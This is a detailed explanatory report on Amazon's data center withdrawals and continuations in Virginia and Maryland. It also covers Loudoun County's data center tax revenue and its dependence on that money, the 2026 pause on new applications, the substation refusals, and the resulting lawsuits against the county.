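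Amazon kept the other two campuses. One of them, the Lake Anna Tech Campus, was planned as seven two-story buildings on 153 acres, according to Data Center Dynamics' *The Amazon factor in Virginia*. Most of the buildings were to be about 256,000 square feet, for a total of some 1.7 million square feet, twice the size of the Ashburn project. By dropping the third campus, Amazon avoided a longer dispute in a county where it still had much to build. It may have withdrawn from the Ashburn project for a similar reason.

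That explanation fits Calvert County, Maryland, less well. Amazon planned three data centers there on part of the grounds of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear power plant. Patti Stueckler, a resident who opposed them and later won a Republican nomination for county commissioner, said the site covered a thousand acres of forest. County commissioners already supported the project when residents first heard of it in February 2026. Officials then set up a website about it and held community meetings with Amazon's staff, but the opposition grew. Opponents were especially worried about the Chesapeake Bay and the Patuxent River, which lie on either side of the county.

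Three incumbent commissioners who had opposed a moratorium on data centers lost in the June primary elections. WCBM's *Amazon abandons Calvert County data centers after community pushes back* (2026) reports that Amazon withdrew in early August. The commissioners were due to vote on a moratorium later that month. A moratorium could presumably have stopped the project, which suggests that Amazon still needed some county approval. The site was part of the power plant's property, so Amazon probably had far less money invested in land there than in Ashburn. Its withdrawal left the forest standing for now.

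Amazon said it left Calvert for business reasons and that politics had no influence. The sequence of events makes this hard to fully believe, although losing local officials' support is also a business problem. In Loudoun, the company readily credited the community. Amazon's public explanations seem to depend partly on the audience. It needed a rezoning in Loudoun, so it had reason to flatter residents and supervisors. In Calvert it had nothing more to ask for and perhaps did not want to encourage opponents of its other projects.

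The two cases also overlapped. Amazon filed its Ashburn plan on 28 July, even though Loudoun officials had been telling it since March that they would fight the project, and it gave up in Calvert within about two weeks. Amazon was therefore not following a general policy of avoiding places where people objected.

### Where Amazon kept going

King George County is almost two hours' drive from Ashburn and had no major data centers when Amazon took an interest in it. Developers were looking at places like it because land and power were running short in Loudoun, according to Bisnow's *Amazon Data Center Campus Planned For King George County, Virginia*. Amazon chose the site of the closed Birchwood power plant, and the county's supervisors approved tax incentives for a $6 billion campus. Less than a month later, the supervisors made a decision that could undo the deal, Bisnow's *Amazon Dealt Setback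 In Plan For $6B Virginia Data Center Campus* reported. Political opposition to data centers was growing across Virginia at the time.

Amazon had not withdrawn as of August 2026. It still planned to build on the 869-acre property, which has room for more than a dozen data centers, although part of the project was in court, according to States Newsroom's *Amazon changes course on water use for Virginia data center campus* (2026). Amazon was giving up a groundwater permit, but the permit was not for cooling, so the campus could go ahead without it.

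In Warrenton, too, Amazon kept pursuing its plans after the town government stopped supporting it. At Great Oak, where its data centers were already running, it paid for quieter equipment.

The local government backing Amazon already had explains these differences better than the size of the projects. Amazon had something to defend in Warrenton and King George, where officials had voted in its favor before they changed course, but it had no comparable approval in Ashburn or Louisa. Calvert Cliffs is harder to place because the commissioners had supported the project, but their support had become unreliable by the time Amazon left. King George is a much bigger project than Ashburn, so Amazon might be expected to fight harder for it, but the company also gave up a whole campus in Louisa and a large site at Calvert Cliffs.

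These five cases are a small and biased sample, because journalists are more likely to report a bitter dispute than a project that goes through quietly. According to Data Center Dynamics, many of Amazon's Virginia projects have probably escaped notice. A complete list would probably contain more sites where Amazon met some opposition and built anyway. Amazon also continues to spend heavily on sites in the region. Bisnow's *Amazon Pays Record $700M For Northern Virginia Data Center Site* reports a purchase more expensive than the Ashburn campus.

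### How the opposition worked

Amazon almost certainly would not have withdrawn without opposition. If nobody had objected, Rizer would have had no reason to ask for a new opinion in July, and county staff would have reviewed the site plan with the 2000 determination still in place. Amazon would then have had a good chance of by-right approval. It had paid a very high price for the land and drawn up plans, and nothing else made public between July and October would explain why it gave up.

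Hostility alone had not stopped Amazon, however. It filed its plan even though Rizer and Briskman had both spoken out in March and residents had complained soon after the sale. More residents objected after the filing, which may have had some effect, but the larger change was that opponents inside the county government began to use its powers. Miller's opinion threatened the by-right route, and the Board's proposals threatened other projects.

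Miller's opinion was probably more important than the county's control over future approvals. If Miller had confirmed that data centers were offices under the 1972 ordinance, Amazon would more likely than not have continued, because it would have had a ruling to defend, as it did in Warrenton. The county's control over future approvals better explains why Amazon approached Randall to negotiate instead of appealing, and perhaps why it offered so much. Delay seems to have mattered least, since Amazon could not have built for years anyway.

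Residents had no vote on the site plan, but they still had indirect influence, because the officials who used these powers were responding to them. Miller and Rizer are appointed, but the supervisors are up for election in November 2027, and the Calvert primaries had just shown that incumbents could lose their seats for defending data centers. Amazon also needs the supervisors' approval for the housing it now wants on the campus.

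## What the county gives up in tax and gains in land and housing

Loudoun County will probably collect about $17 million a year less in tax, starting in the early 2030s, than it would have if the four data centers had been built. This rough estimate equals about 1.4 percent of what data centers now pay the county. In return, the county gets land, $5 million for housing and, later, a neighborhood whose residents will pay taxes and use schools. The neighborhood may well cost the county more than it brings in, depending on how many homes builders put there and who lives in them.

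### How Loudoun taxes a data center

Data center owners pay Loudoun two main taxes. The real property tax, on land and buildings, is $0.805 per $100 of assessed value, the same rate homeowners pay. The personal property tax on servers and other equipment is $4.15 per $100, more than five times as high. The supervisors left both rates unchanged for 2026, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*, and the equipment rate will stay the same through 2027. Amazon would also have owed the small Route 28 road tax on the campus.

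Data center buildings have an average assessed value of $858 a square foot, compared with $213 for retail and $182 for offices, according to Rizer's slide presentation *Workloads Watts Where They Land* (2025). At that value, the tax on 800,000 square feet would be about $5.5 million a year. Assessed values change quickly, though. Bacon's Rebellion's *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners* quotes an earlier county figure of $609, which would make the bill about $3.9 million. Part of the value is in the fixtures. Virginia assessors count these with the building when a company runs a data center for its own use, according to *Taxation Data Centers* (2023), VALTA's guide for local tax auditors.

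Most of the money comes from the servers. The county taxes a share of what the owner originally paid for them, including shipping and installation, and the share falls each year. Robert Wertz, the commissioner of the revenue, who oversees assessments, changed the shares from January 2026 after consultants compared them with market values, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*. The new shares, as listed in DMA's *Virginia Loudoun County Property Tax Updates*, a tax consultancy's note to businesses, would produce these bills:

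| Tax year after purchase | Taxable share of original cost | Tax on $100 million of servers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | $2.49 million |
| Second | 45% | $1.87 million |
| Third | 30% | $1.25 million |
| Fourth | 15% | $0.62 million |
| Fifth | 10% | $0.42 million |
| Sixth and later | 5% | $0.21 million a year |

Over five years the owner pays about $6.6 million. Under the old shares of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the total was about $6.2 million, and more of it came in the later years.

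An owner who replaces the servers every five years at the same cost pays an average of $1.33 million a year in tax. Replacing them every three years raises the average to $1.87 million, and keeping them past the fifth year cuts the bill to about $210,000. The county's revenue depends heavily on how often companies buy new machines, even if no new buildings go up.

Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reports that Loudoun has had to keep approving new data centers because older ones bring in less. But City Journal, published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that revenue from existing buildings keeps rising as owners install more expensive chips. Both are possible under the schedule. Marketplace is right that aging servers bring in less tax, but a company that replaces them regularly can keep an old building's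 tax bill steady or raise it.

### The state's sales tax exemption

Sales tax in Northern Virginia is normally 6 percent, so the state's exemption for data center equipment saves the buyer $6 million on $100 million of servers. That is nearly as much as Loudoun collects in property tax on the servers over five years. Without the exemption, about $1 million of the $6 million would go to the county and most of the rest to the state. The exemption also covers replacement equipment, but companies still pay sales tax on building improvements and fixtures, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026).

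The exemption nearly ended in 2026, when state senators wanted to repeal it and the dispute held up the state budget until a week before the deadline. Andrews (2026) reported that on 22 June the legislature agreed instead to tax the electricity that data centers use, and that senators promised to keep seeking repeal. Rizer had argued against changing the terms early. "We gave our word that through 2035, the tax incentive would be in place," he said, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*.

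The electricity tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour and runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2028. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), the state keeps up to $600 million a year for its general fund and refunds operators nearly everything above that. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm advising operators on the change, warned them that Virginia might again change how it taxes the industry. Amazon could not have opened its Ashburn buildings before the tax expires, so it would have paid the tax there only if the legislature extended it.

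*Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that critics say the exemption costs more than the property taxes bring in. George Mason University's *STEP Brief 05 Data Centers* (2026), drawing on the state auditors at JLARC, puts the cost at about $2.7 billion over the ten fiscal years to 2024. For each dollar of tax exempted, the state got back about 48 cents in other state revenue. That figure leaves out the property tax that counties collect, which Loudoun alone expects to total about $1.3 billion this year. People all over Virginia bear most of the cost of the exemption, while the property tax stays in the few counties that have data centers, so the arrangement can greatly benefit a homeowner in Ashburn at the expense of a taxpayer in Roanoke.

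### What the four buildings might have paid

Data centers paid Loudoun about $1.2 billion in tax in fiscal 2026, on about 56.5 million square feet, according to county figures cited by Hong. In 2015 they paid about $150 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*. City Journal reports that the county expects them to pay nearly $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, including $417 million in real property tax and $879 million in equipment tax.

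The percentages reported with these amounts are shares of different totals. Hong describes the 2026 amount as 39 percent of the county's overall budget, but that would make the budget about $3.1 billion, and the 2027 budget is $5.4 billion. The 39 percent is probably a share of the general fund, the county's main operating account, because Rizer puts the industry's share of that fund at 38 percent. City Journal's 45 percent for 2027 is a share of county tax revenue, so the industry's share has not necessarily risen by six points in a year.

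Dividing $1.2 billion by 56.5 million square feet gives about $21 a square foot. At that rate, 800,000 square feet would pay about $17 million a year. The average seems fairly stable, since the county's budget director put it at upwards of $20 in 2019, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend*. But a new Amazon building might be far from average, and the result moves a good deal with the assumptions:

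| Assumption | Estimated tax a year |
|---|---|
| 800,000 square feet at the fiscal 2026 average | $17 million |
| 800,000 square feet at the fiscal 2027 average | $18 million |
| 400,000 square feet at the fiscal 2026 average | $8.5 million |
| 800,000 square feet, with servers worth half the 2027 average | $12 million |
| 800,000 square feet, with servers worth twice the 2027 average | $31 million |

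The third row is unlikely, because 400,000 square feet is probably the buildings' footprint. Another source of error is the county's total floor area, which was about 49 million square feet in 2025. If most of the fiscal 2026 revenue came from that space, the average was closer to $24 per square foot, and the four buildings would have generated nearly $20 million in tax.

The tax estimate depends most on the value of the servers. The 2027 average implies that Amazon would have filled the buildings with equipment that cost about $940 million new, if it replaced everything on a five-year cycle. Servers with the newest AI chips cost much more for the same floor space. If Amazon had installed $3 billion of them on the same cycle, it would have paid about $40 million a year in equipment tax alone. The $17 million estimate is therefore reasonable for an ordinary cloud data center but possibly much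 too low for one built for AI.

The county would also have waited years for the money. The university might have stayed until 2031, and building and equipping the data centers would have taken perhaps two more years. If 2033 had been the first full year of revenue, the county would have collected about $68 million by the end of 2036, at $17 million a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, $17 million in 2033 is worth about $12 million today. If the university had left earlier, the revenue would have started sooner.

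Loudoun loses much less if Amazon puts the same servers on other land in the county. Amazon already owns plenty of land there, and it told JoJack that it paid Loudoun more than $2.1 billion in property taxes and fees from 2016 through 2025. But Rizer told Northern Virginia Magazine that the county was running out of room for very large campuses, and the supervisors have since paused new applications. Some of the capacity, and the tax revenue from it, will probably go to other counties.

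The loss is small for residents. According to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*, each cent on the real property rate was worth $17.3 million in fiscal 2026, so the county could replace the lost revenue by raising the rate about one cent. The owner of a home assessed at $800,000 would pay $80 more a year. Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired teacher whom Marketplace met at a county open house, said she would pay up to $1,500 a year to stop data centers. Few of her neighbors may be willing to pay that much, but keeping these four off the campus costs far less.

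### What homes and shops would pay, and what they would cost

The county's clearest gains are the donated land, which has a stated value of about $65 million, and the $5 million for housing. The cash equals about three and a half months of the estimated lost tax, or a sixth of the $29 million that the county budgeted for its housing fund in fiscal 2027. The land will not produce tax, whereas a private owner would owe about $520,000 a year on it at its stated value. The county will also have to pay to run whatever it builds there.

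Owners of the homes on Amazon's remaining 97 acres will pay tax every year. A household with a home assessed at $600,000 and two cars worth $40,000 together would pay about $6,000 a year at the current real property rate and the vehicle rate planned for 2027.

Schools are the largest cost that new homes bring to the county. Loudoun's school system has a $2.1 billion operating budget and roughly 80,000 students, or about $26,000 per student. State and federal money covers some of that. If the county pays two-thirds, each student costs it about $17,500 a year, nearly three times what the example home pays in tax. A new neighborhood of such homes would cover its school costs only if it had at most about one public school student for every three homes.

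The county also pays for police, fire stations, libraries and other services. City Journal reports that data center revenue exceeds all county spending outside the school system, which puts that spending at a little under $3,000 for each of about 440,000 residents. A new resident adds less than the average because some costs, such as the sheriff's salary, do not rise with population. If each new resident adds half the average and each home has 2.5 people, these services would cost about $3,700 a home.

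On those assumptions, 1,000 homes would bring in about $6 million a year. They would cost the county about $8 million if there were one student for every four homes and about $12.5 million if there were one for every two, leaving a shortfall of $2 million to around $6.5 million. Including the lost data center revenue, the county would be $19 million to $23.5 million a year worse off than with data centers.

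These sums are only illustrative. The extra students will cost less than average if nearby schools have empty seats and more if the county has to build a school, though it could ask the developer to help pay for construction. Some residents may move from elsewhere in Loudoun and add no new students to the county's schools. Apartments usually house fewer children than townhouses but bring in less tax per unit, and housing for retirees could easily leave the county with a surplus.

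Shops would make up only a little of the lost tax. At the average retail value of $213 a square foot, 100,000 square feet would pay about $170,000 a year in real property tax. The county also gets one cent of sales tax on each dollar spent, so annual sales of $400 a square foot would bring in another $400,000, though some of that spending would otherwise have gone to other shops in Loudoun. The same floor area of data center pays about $2.1 million.

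Nobody can calculate the net effect until Amazon files a rezoning plan that states the number of homes, their type and how many must be attainable. At 20 homes an acre, the 97 acres would hold about 1,940, and the shortfalls above would nearly double. The number of students per home and the price of the homes matter just as much. Attainable homes bring in less tax because they sell for less, but the county wants them most. A tax comparison is a poor guide to whether homes are worth building, because almost any county that judged land only by its tax yield would build very few.

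### The argument over dependence

Data centers have brought Loudoun a great deal of tax revenue. The real property tax rate was $1.285 per $100 of assessed value in fiscal 2012, according to Rizer's presentation, and it has since fallen by 48 cents. It is about 30 percent below the rates in nearby Fairfax and Alexandria, according to City Journal. The county estimates that it spends about 4 cents serving data centers for each dollar of tax they pay, compared with about 25 cents for other commercial property. Data centers add no students to the schools and put few cars on the road.

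Rizer says data centers save the average homeowner about $3,800 a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County’s commercial tax base initiative*. A 48-cent cut in the tax rate saves almost exactly that much on a home assessed at $790,000, so he seems to credit data centers with the whole cut. But rising home values also let a county lower its rate without collecting less from each owner. In 2026, the average homeowner's bill rose by about $141 even though the rate stayed the same.

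But Rizer's figure is too low by another measure. Data centers made up $42.3 billion of the county's $170.5 billion real property tax base in 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Future of Property Values and Power in Virginia's Loudoun County*. To raise $1.2 billion from all other land and buildings, the county would have to add about 94 cents to the rate, more than doubling it. In practice, the county would cut spending long before raising the rate that much.

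The size of that number is also the argument against relying on the industry. Loudoun Coalition, a local group, calculates in its *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) that data centers supply 45 percent of local taxes and 69 percent of this year's increase. The group wants the county to slow its spending and use "excess" data center money to avoid new debt. It also wants more of the growth in revenue to come from homeowners, who will be hard to persuade.

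Revenue has already fallen short once, when data center construction slowed early in the pandemic and left a $60 million gap in the budget, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Center Alley has lessons to teach. Is metro Atlanta listening* (2025). The county filled the gap from reserves, which stood at about $1.4 billion in 2025. The county has also had a Revenue Stabilization Fund since 2023, and the proposed fiscal 2026 budget added $47.7 million to that fund. Supervisor Kristen Umstattd said the county built up reserves so that it "did not become overly reliant" on the industry.

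Wertz described the fund to Marketplace as protection against "blips in the budget", and it would be too small for anything much worse. If companies that had been buying the same amount of equipment every year stopped buying but kept their old servers, the taxable value of the equipment would drop by about a third in the first year. On the 2027 figures, that would cost the county roughly $300 million. The county's full reserves could cover the losses for the first two years but probably not the third. A complete halt is very unlikely while demand for computing is growing, but companies could cause a smaller loss by keeping servers for six or seven years instead of five.

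The county could also raise more revenue by increasing its tax rate on data center equipment. Neighboring Prince William County's data center revenue rose 77 percent in 2024 after it increased its equipment rate, according to its *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025), though new buildings probably contributed. Loudoun has less room to do this because its rate is already high and companies could choose states such as Ohio and Pennsylvania, which do not tax such equipment, according to a West Virginia State Treasurer's Office briefing on data center taxes.

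The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Homeowners have gained a lot from data centers, and the county would be in serious trouble if the revenue fell quickly. The sensible response is to spend more of the money on one-time costs, as the supervisors have begun to do. The county's six-year construction plan for fiscal 2027 to 2032 draws $1.25 billion from local taxes, up from $903 million in the plan that began two years earlier. Schools and salaries are harder because the county has to pay for them every year and their cost keeps rising. If data centers stop growing, Loudoun will lose the source of most of its new revenue and will have to choose between higher tax rates and slower growth in spending, even if the existing buildings still bring in $1.3 billion a year.

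## How Loudoun has restricted other data centers, and the lawsuits that followed

Loudoun County depends on data center revenue, but its Board of Supervisors spent much of 2026 trying to slow the industry's growth. The board considered withdrawing an exemption from 23 unbuilt projects, refused two other applications, and in November adopted a countywide pause that lasts until September 2027. Virginia law gives counties little power to stop handling applications. By late November, two companies had sued the county over the refusals, not the pause, for a total of $344 million.

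### The July vote and the county attorney's warning

On 22 July 2026, six days before Amazon filed its site plan for the campus, the supervisors voted 6 to 1, with two members not voting, for Juli Briskman's motion to have staff prepare a pause on data center and substation applications. The pause was to last until the county finished revising its data center standards. Staff were to return on 15 September with a proposal and a legal analysis. According to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026), the motion also covered site plans, which staff approve without a Board vote.

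Briskman said the industry had grown in Loudoun "with little oversight" and before anyone understood its effects. She told States Newsroom that the county relied too much on data centers for revenue and needed a more varied economy. The one opponent could not imagine the county adopting a pause without being sued, according to *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» рассматривает мораторий на новые ЦОД* (2026), the Russian technology site ServerNews' summary of a Data Center Dynamics report.

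The county attorney, Leo Rogers, was also cautious. He advised that moratoria are illegal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances, according to *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV*, a note to developers from the law firm Venable. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which a locality has only the powers that the state legislature expressly grants and those that the granted powers necessarily imply. If a power is in doubt, courts normally conclude that the locality lacks it.

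Virginia's legislature lets counties write zoning rules and decide on special exceptions. It has not given counties a general power to stop handling applications, and it has set deadlines for deciding some of them. In *Board of Supervisors v. Horne* (1975), the Supreme Court of Virginia struck down a Fairfax County freeze on site plans and subdivision plats because no state law authorized it.

Rogers mentioned Virginia Beach, which held back building permits during a water crisis, as an example of a delay that might be legal. Loudoun could compare its strained electricity grid to that shortage, but the situations are not very similar. Virginia Beach runs its own water system, so it would have had to supply the new buildings itself. In Loudoun, the utilities and the State Corporation Commission are responsible for electricity, so a court might doubt that a shortage gives the county any extra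 power over land use.

Rogers also advised that a pause probably could not cover by-right applications, which staff approve. Pausing them would withhold an approval the law already grants. Delaying a special exception takes away less, because the Board could refuse it anyway. If Rogers was right, the pause would not have stopped Amazon's campus plan, because Amazon had asked for by-right approval.

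### The 23 grandfathered projects

When the Board ended by-right approval in March 2025, it let some pending applications continue under the old rules, which allowed staff to approve them. By September 2026, 23 of these exempt data centers were in development but not yet built. In a separate proposal, Briskman and another supervisor, Laura TeKrony, sought to make these projects face the same rules, hearings and Board vote as new ones, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

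Fitzgerald and Yurrita write that the resolution would have put an expiration date on the projects' plans. Presumably a developer who missed the date would have needed a special exception. At the meeting on 1 September, Michelle Jurgens, who lives near the university campus, said that she and her husband had thought about moving but did not know where they would go. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition argued that the uncertainty would hurt the county's reputation with businesses. The supervisors put off the vote, asked Rogers for a legal opinion and planned to take up the resolution again on 6 October.

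A developer who had an approved final site plan and had spent heavily because of it would probably have a vested right to build, whatever the Board decided. In 2025 the Loudoun Wildlife Conservancy, a local environmental group, opposed grandfathering, arguing that state law already protected vested rights and the county did not need to exempt anyone else. If so, ending the exemption would affect only developers who did not yet have a vested right.

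But the Board had encouraged those developers to rely on its 2025 resolution. To keep the exemption, they had to pursue their applications diligently, which meant paying engineers and lawyers. A developer who did so and then lost the exemption would have a sympathetic case but might still lose, because the resolution was a general rule and did not approve any specific project.

The exemption seems to have lasted at least into November. ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* (2026), another summary of reporting by Data Center Dynamics, described it on 20 November as still in force, though the Board could end it later.

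### The Board's decisions on substations

On 15 September the supervisors advanced the proposed pause but did not yet adopt it. They also refused a special exception for the Tech Park at Dulles substation, near the airport. Such a refusal can hurt a developer as much as losing the data center itself.

Northern Virginia's local governments used to treat substations as routine utility equipment. Venable's *Powering Data Center Growth* (2026) describes how this has changed. Fairfax County now requires larger setbacks and better screening, and allows substations by right in fewer places. Loudoun's supervisors have begun to distinguish substations that keep the regional grid running from those that mainly connect new data centers to it.

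Voltgrid News' *Loudoun County Sued for $334M Over Data Center, Substation Denials* (2026) quotes a release in which the county said the Dulles substation was not a "grid reliability" project. Supervisors worried that it would attract more heavy users of electricity and require new high-voltage lines. In his motion to deny the substation, Supervisor Matthew Letourneau also cited the county's comprehensive plan.

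On 20 October, the day Phyllis Randall announced the Amazon agreement, the Board voted 7 to 2 to refuse a request from the company Quantum Park to enlarge the area it could build on at an approved campus along Loudoun County Parkway. Kristen Umstattd and Caleb Kershner, who had also opposed ending by-right approval in 2025, voted against the refusal. In her motion, Supervisor Sylvia Glass said that substations did not suit the uses planned for the area, that the project did not fit the comprehensive plan, and that another substation would add to the strain on the grid. The company had therefore probably asked for a substation too.

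Two weeks later, on 5 November, the Board voted 6 to 3 to approve Dominion Energy's Golden Substation in Sterling, with Randall, Briskman and TeKrony opposed, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026). Supporters said the substation was needed to keep power reliable as demand grew in eastern Loudoun. Dominion had also agreed to supply grid power to Vantage's data center in Sterling in about two years, instead of in 2040. Vantage would then dismantle the gas turbines that neighbors have complained about.

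The supervisors had no comparable power over Vantage, but they could withhold a permit Dominion wanted. As a result, the neighbors may get relief about 12 years early. Opponents of the deal thought the Board should judge the substation separately from promises about the turbines. They also said Dominion had not answered the concerns that had led the Board to delay an earlier vote.

The approval makes reliability projects look less distinct from other substations. Golden is supposed to strengthen the grid for everyone, but the agreement that secured it was about power for a data center. The county can reply that Vantage's data center already exists and runs on gas, so connecting it to the grid removes a source of noise and fumes. A new substation for a larger campus would add noise and fumes if it led to more construction.

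### The pause adopted on 17 November

The Board adopted the pause by seven votes to one, with one abstention. It backdated the pause to 15 September 2026 and set it to run for up to twelve months from that date, which left about ten months when the supervisors voted. *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026) therefore gives the length as ten months, while *Loudoun County, U.S. Data Center Capital, Pauses New Data Center Projects* (Cornfield, 2026) gives it as twelve.

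ServerNews gives this breakdown of the 33 applications already before the county:

| What the developer wants to build | Applications |
|---|---|
| Data center only | 10 |
| Data center and substation together | 10 |
| Substation not solely for grid reliability | 12 |
| Substation for grid reliability | 1 |

More of the applications involve a substation than a data center, so a pause on data centers alone would have left out over a third of them. The Board may still consider exceptions for applications that involve the reliability of the grid. The last application in the table is the most likely to qualify, but a developer with a mixed project could also try to show that part of it helps the wider network.

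The county release cited by Voltgrid News describes these 33 applications as "legislative," meaning that the Board, rather than the staff, decides them. The pause is therefore narrower than Briskman's July motion, which included site plans, and it fits Rogers's advice. The county has also set an end date and presented the pause as time to finish its new standards. All of this helps its legal case, because the Board can say that it has not banned anything or changed anyone's zoning, and has only postponed decisions that were its own to make.

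An applicant could respond that the power to refuse an application does not include the power to leave it undecided. *Horne* concerned the kind of plans that staff review, so it does not settle the question for special exceptions, but its reasoning about unauthorized freezes could extend to them. Rezonings are a particular problem for the county because any application filed before 15 September 2026 will reach the state's 12-month decision deadline before a full 12-month pause ends.

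A developer who won this argument might still gain little, because a court would probably order the Board to decide the application, and the Board could then refuse it. Many applicants may prefer to wait for a vote they have some chance of winning. A lawsuit makes more sense for a developer whose financing or power contract will expire during the pause.

Applicants will often wait longer than the pause itself, as ServerNews reports that the county will need several more months after September 2027 to work through the backlog. The Board elected in November 2027 may decide many of the 33 applications. At the meeting on 17 November, the Data Center Coalition warned that a sharp change in policy would lead to lawsuits and disrupt investment plans.

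The pause also gives the former university campus only limited protection. A buyer who filed another by-right site plan there could argue that the pause covers only applications the Board decides. But the buyer would probably need a substation, and the pause does cover those. The pause is due to end in September 2027, about a month before the earliest date Randall gave for the rezoning vote.

### The new standards for data centers

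The county calls the revision Phase 2 of its Data Center Standards and Locations project. Phase 1 was the March 2025 decision to require special exceptions. Phase 2 is meant to define an acceptable data center for supervisors and developers. Eight of the nine supervisors voted for the work plan on 16 September 2025, according to Clifton (2025), in *Loudoun BOS approves Phase 2 of data center plan*.

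The main subjects are:

- **Noise:** limits written specifically for data centers.
- **Siting and design:** building heights, landscaping, lighting, parking and buffers between data centers and their neighbors.
- **Substations:** a clearer definition, standards for their appearance and a procedure for approving them.
- **On-site power:** rules for generators, including their emissions, and for large batteries.

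For each problem, staff are to decide whether a general policy, a zoning rule or conditions on individual projects would work best. A fixed noise limit is easier for a developer to plan for and for the county to enforce. Conditions can account for a particular hill or row of houses, but they depend on how well the supervisors negotiate each one. The project manager, Abdul Jaffari, told the Board that staff did not want to place unintended burdens on existing data centers, so people who already live beside one may see little change.

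Phase 2 does not change where zoning allows data centers, but the supervisors added one policy on location. They told staff to write into the county's general plan that data centers should stay out of most of the Transition Policy Area, except for two types of industrial land there. The county wants to keep the area less intensively developed than its industrial land.

The main target was Dulles Cloud South, a proposal for land south of Route 50. TeKrony said it would have allowed 56 million square feet of data centers, about as much as the whole county has now. Rogers told the supervisors that adopting the motion would give them "a justifiable basis" for refusing an application there, even before Phase 2 was finished. The policy also helps the county in court, because a refusal that follows a published plan is easier to defend than one that seems to respond to public anger at a meeting.

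Staff originally aimed for a final Board vote in December 2026, but Jaffari warned that extra work sessions could push it into 2027. The county held open houses on 28 and 30 September 2026, and the Loudoun Wildlife Conservancy expects the Planning Commission to consider a draft in February 2027. FOX 5 DC reports a completion date of spring 2027. If the county meets that date, the standards will be ready several months before the pause ends. The Board could then lift the pause early or keep the extra months as a margin for delay.

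The new standards may do little about the 23 grandfathered projects. Loudoun County describes Phase 2 as a way to deal with problems through the special exception process, which those projects do not have to go through. This helps explain why Briskman and TeKrony wanted to end the exemption before the standards were finished. Otherwise, developers could build all 23 data centers under the old rules during the two years the county might spend writing new ones.

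### The two lawsuits

*Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* (Key, 2026) reported on 4 December that both companies had sued the county and its Board of Supervisors. They had sued by 27 November, when Umstattd emailed constituents about the cases.

Quantum Park LLC is suing in Loudoun County Circuit Court for $184 million over the refusal on 20 October. The other plaintiff, Ox LLC, wants $160 million, apparently over the substation that the Board refused on 15 September. The site in its case is near Old Ox Road and West Perimeter Road, but the county has not publicly linked the company to the Tech Park at Dulles application. The two claims total $344 million, not the $334 million in Voltgrid News' headline.

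Virginia normally gives a landowner 30 days to challenge a refused special exception in court. If the companies met that deadline, Ox sued by 15 October and Quantum Park by 19 November. The county would then have been facing Ox's lawsuit when the supervisors voted on Quantum Park's request, and possibly both lawsuits when they adopted the pause. Supervisors had at least received threatening letters before the November vote.

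Umstattd wrote that paying both claims would be equivalent to a 20 percent increase in real estate tax bills. That is roughly right but a little low, because the $344 million claimed equals about 20 cents on the tax rate, or a quarter of the current rate. If the county raised all the money in one year, the owner of a home assessed at $800,000 would pay about $1,600 more. The county would be more likely to use its reserves, which in 2025 were about four times the amount claimed.

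The county is unlikely to have to pay anything close to that. A Virginia court that finds a refusal unlawful usually sets it aside or sends the application back to the Board rather than awarding lost profits. State law does allow damages when a locality bases a refusal on an unconstitutional condition, such as a demand for land or money unrelated to the project's effects. A company can also claim that the refusal took its property without compensation, but this is hard to prove while the land has other valuable uses, and Quantum Park still has an approved campus.

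Voltgrid News reports the sums but not the legal grounds, so the strength of the claims is still unclear. The county has an advantage because Virginia courts uphold a Board's zoning decision if reasonable people could disagree about it. The county's argument about the comprehensive plan is a conventional reason for refusing a project and probably the safest. Its argument about the grid is newer, and the companies could reply that utilities and state regulators decide whether the grid can handle more demand, and that the Board approved Golden soon afterward in a deal to power a data center.

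More lawsuits may follow. After the vote on the pause, a lawyer for several data companies used Virginia's Freedom of Information Act to request all the supervisors' emails about data centers. Umstattd inferred that other lawsuits were "under serious consideration". She had voted against refusing Quantum Park, so she had reason to stress the consequences of refusing it, but lawyers often request such records when preparing a case.

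### What other Virginia localities have done

Prince William County took the legally safer step of changing its zoning. Lewis reports in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals* that the county's supervisors voted unanimously on 22 September 2026 to end by-right approval. Since 2016 the county had allowed data centers by right in a special zone meant to attract them. Lewis says both that the county was shrinking this zone and that the vote ended by-right approval countywide, so it is not quite clear whether any by-right land remains. The change does not affect data centers already built, under construction or operating under an existing site plan.

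The same evening, the Prince William supervisors unanimously rejected a Dominion substation on Vint Hill Road. Dominion had described it as essential for a reliable grid serving homes, hospitals and other customers, including data centers. In Loudoun, a reliability argument did persuade a divided Board to approve Golden.

Some people in Prince William want a pause like the one Loudoun was considering, and on 30 October *Gainesville residents seek 12-month data center pause* (Potomac Local News, 2026) covered their rally for one. In August, Supervisor Kenny Boddye had asked the state to give localities explicit authority to defer decisions on projects that need a lot of power or water (Kiser, 2026, *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority to Pause High-Demand Projects*). His request suggests that local officials do not trust their existing powers to support a pause. A state law granting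 that authority would remove most of the doubt about Loudoun's power to impose one.

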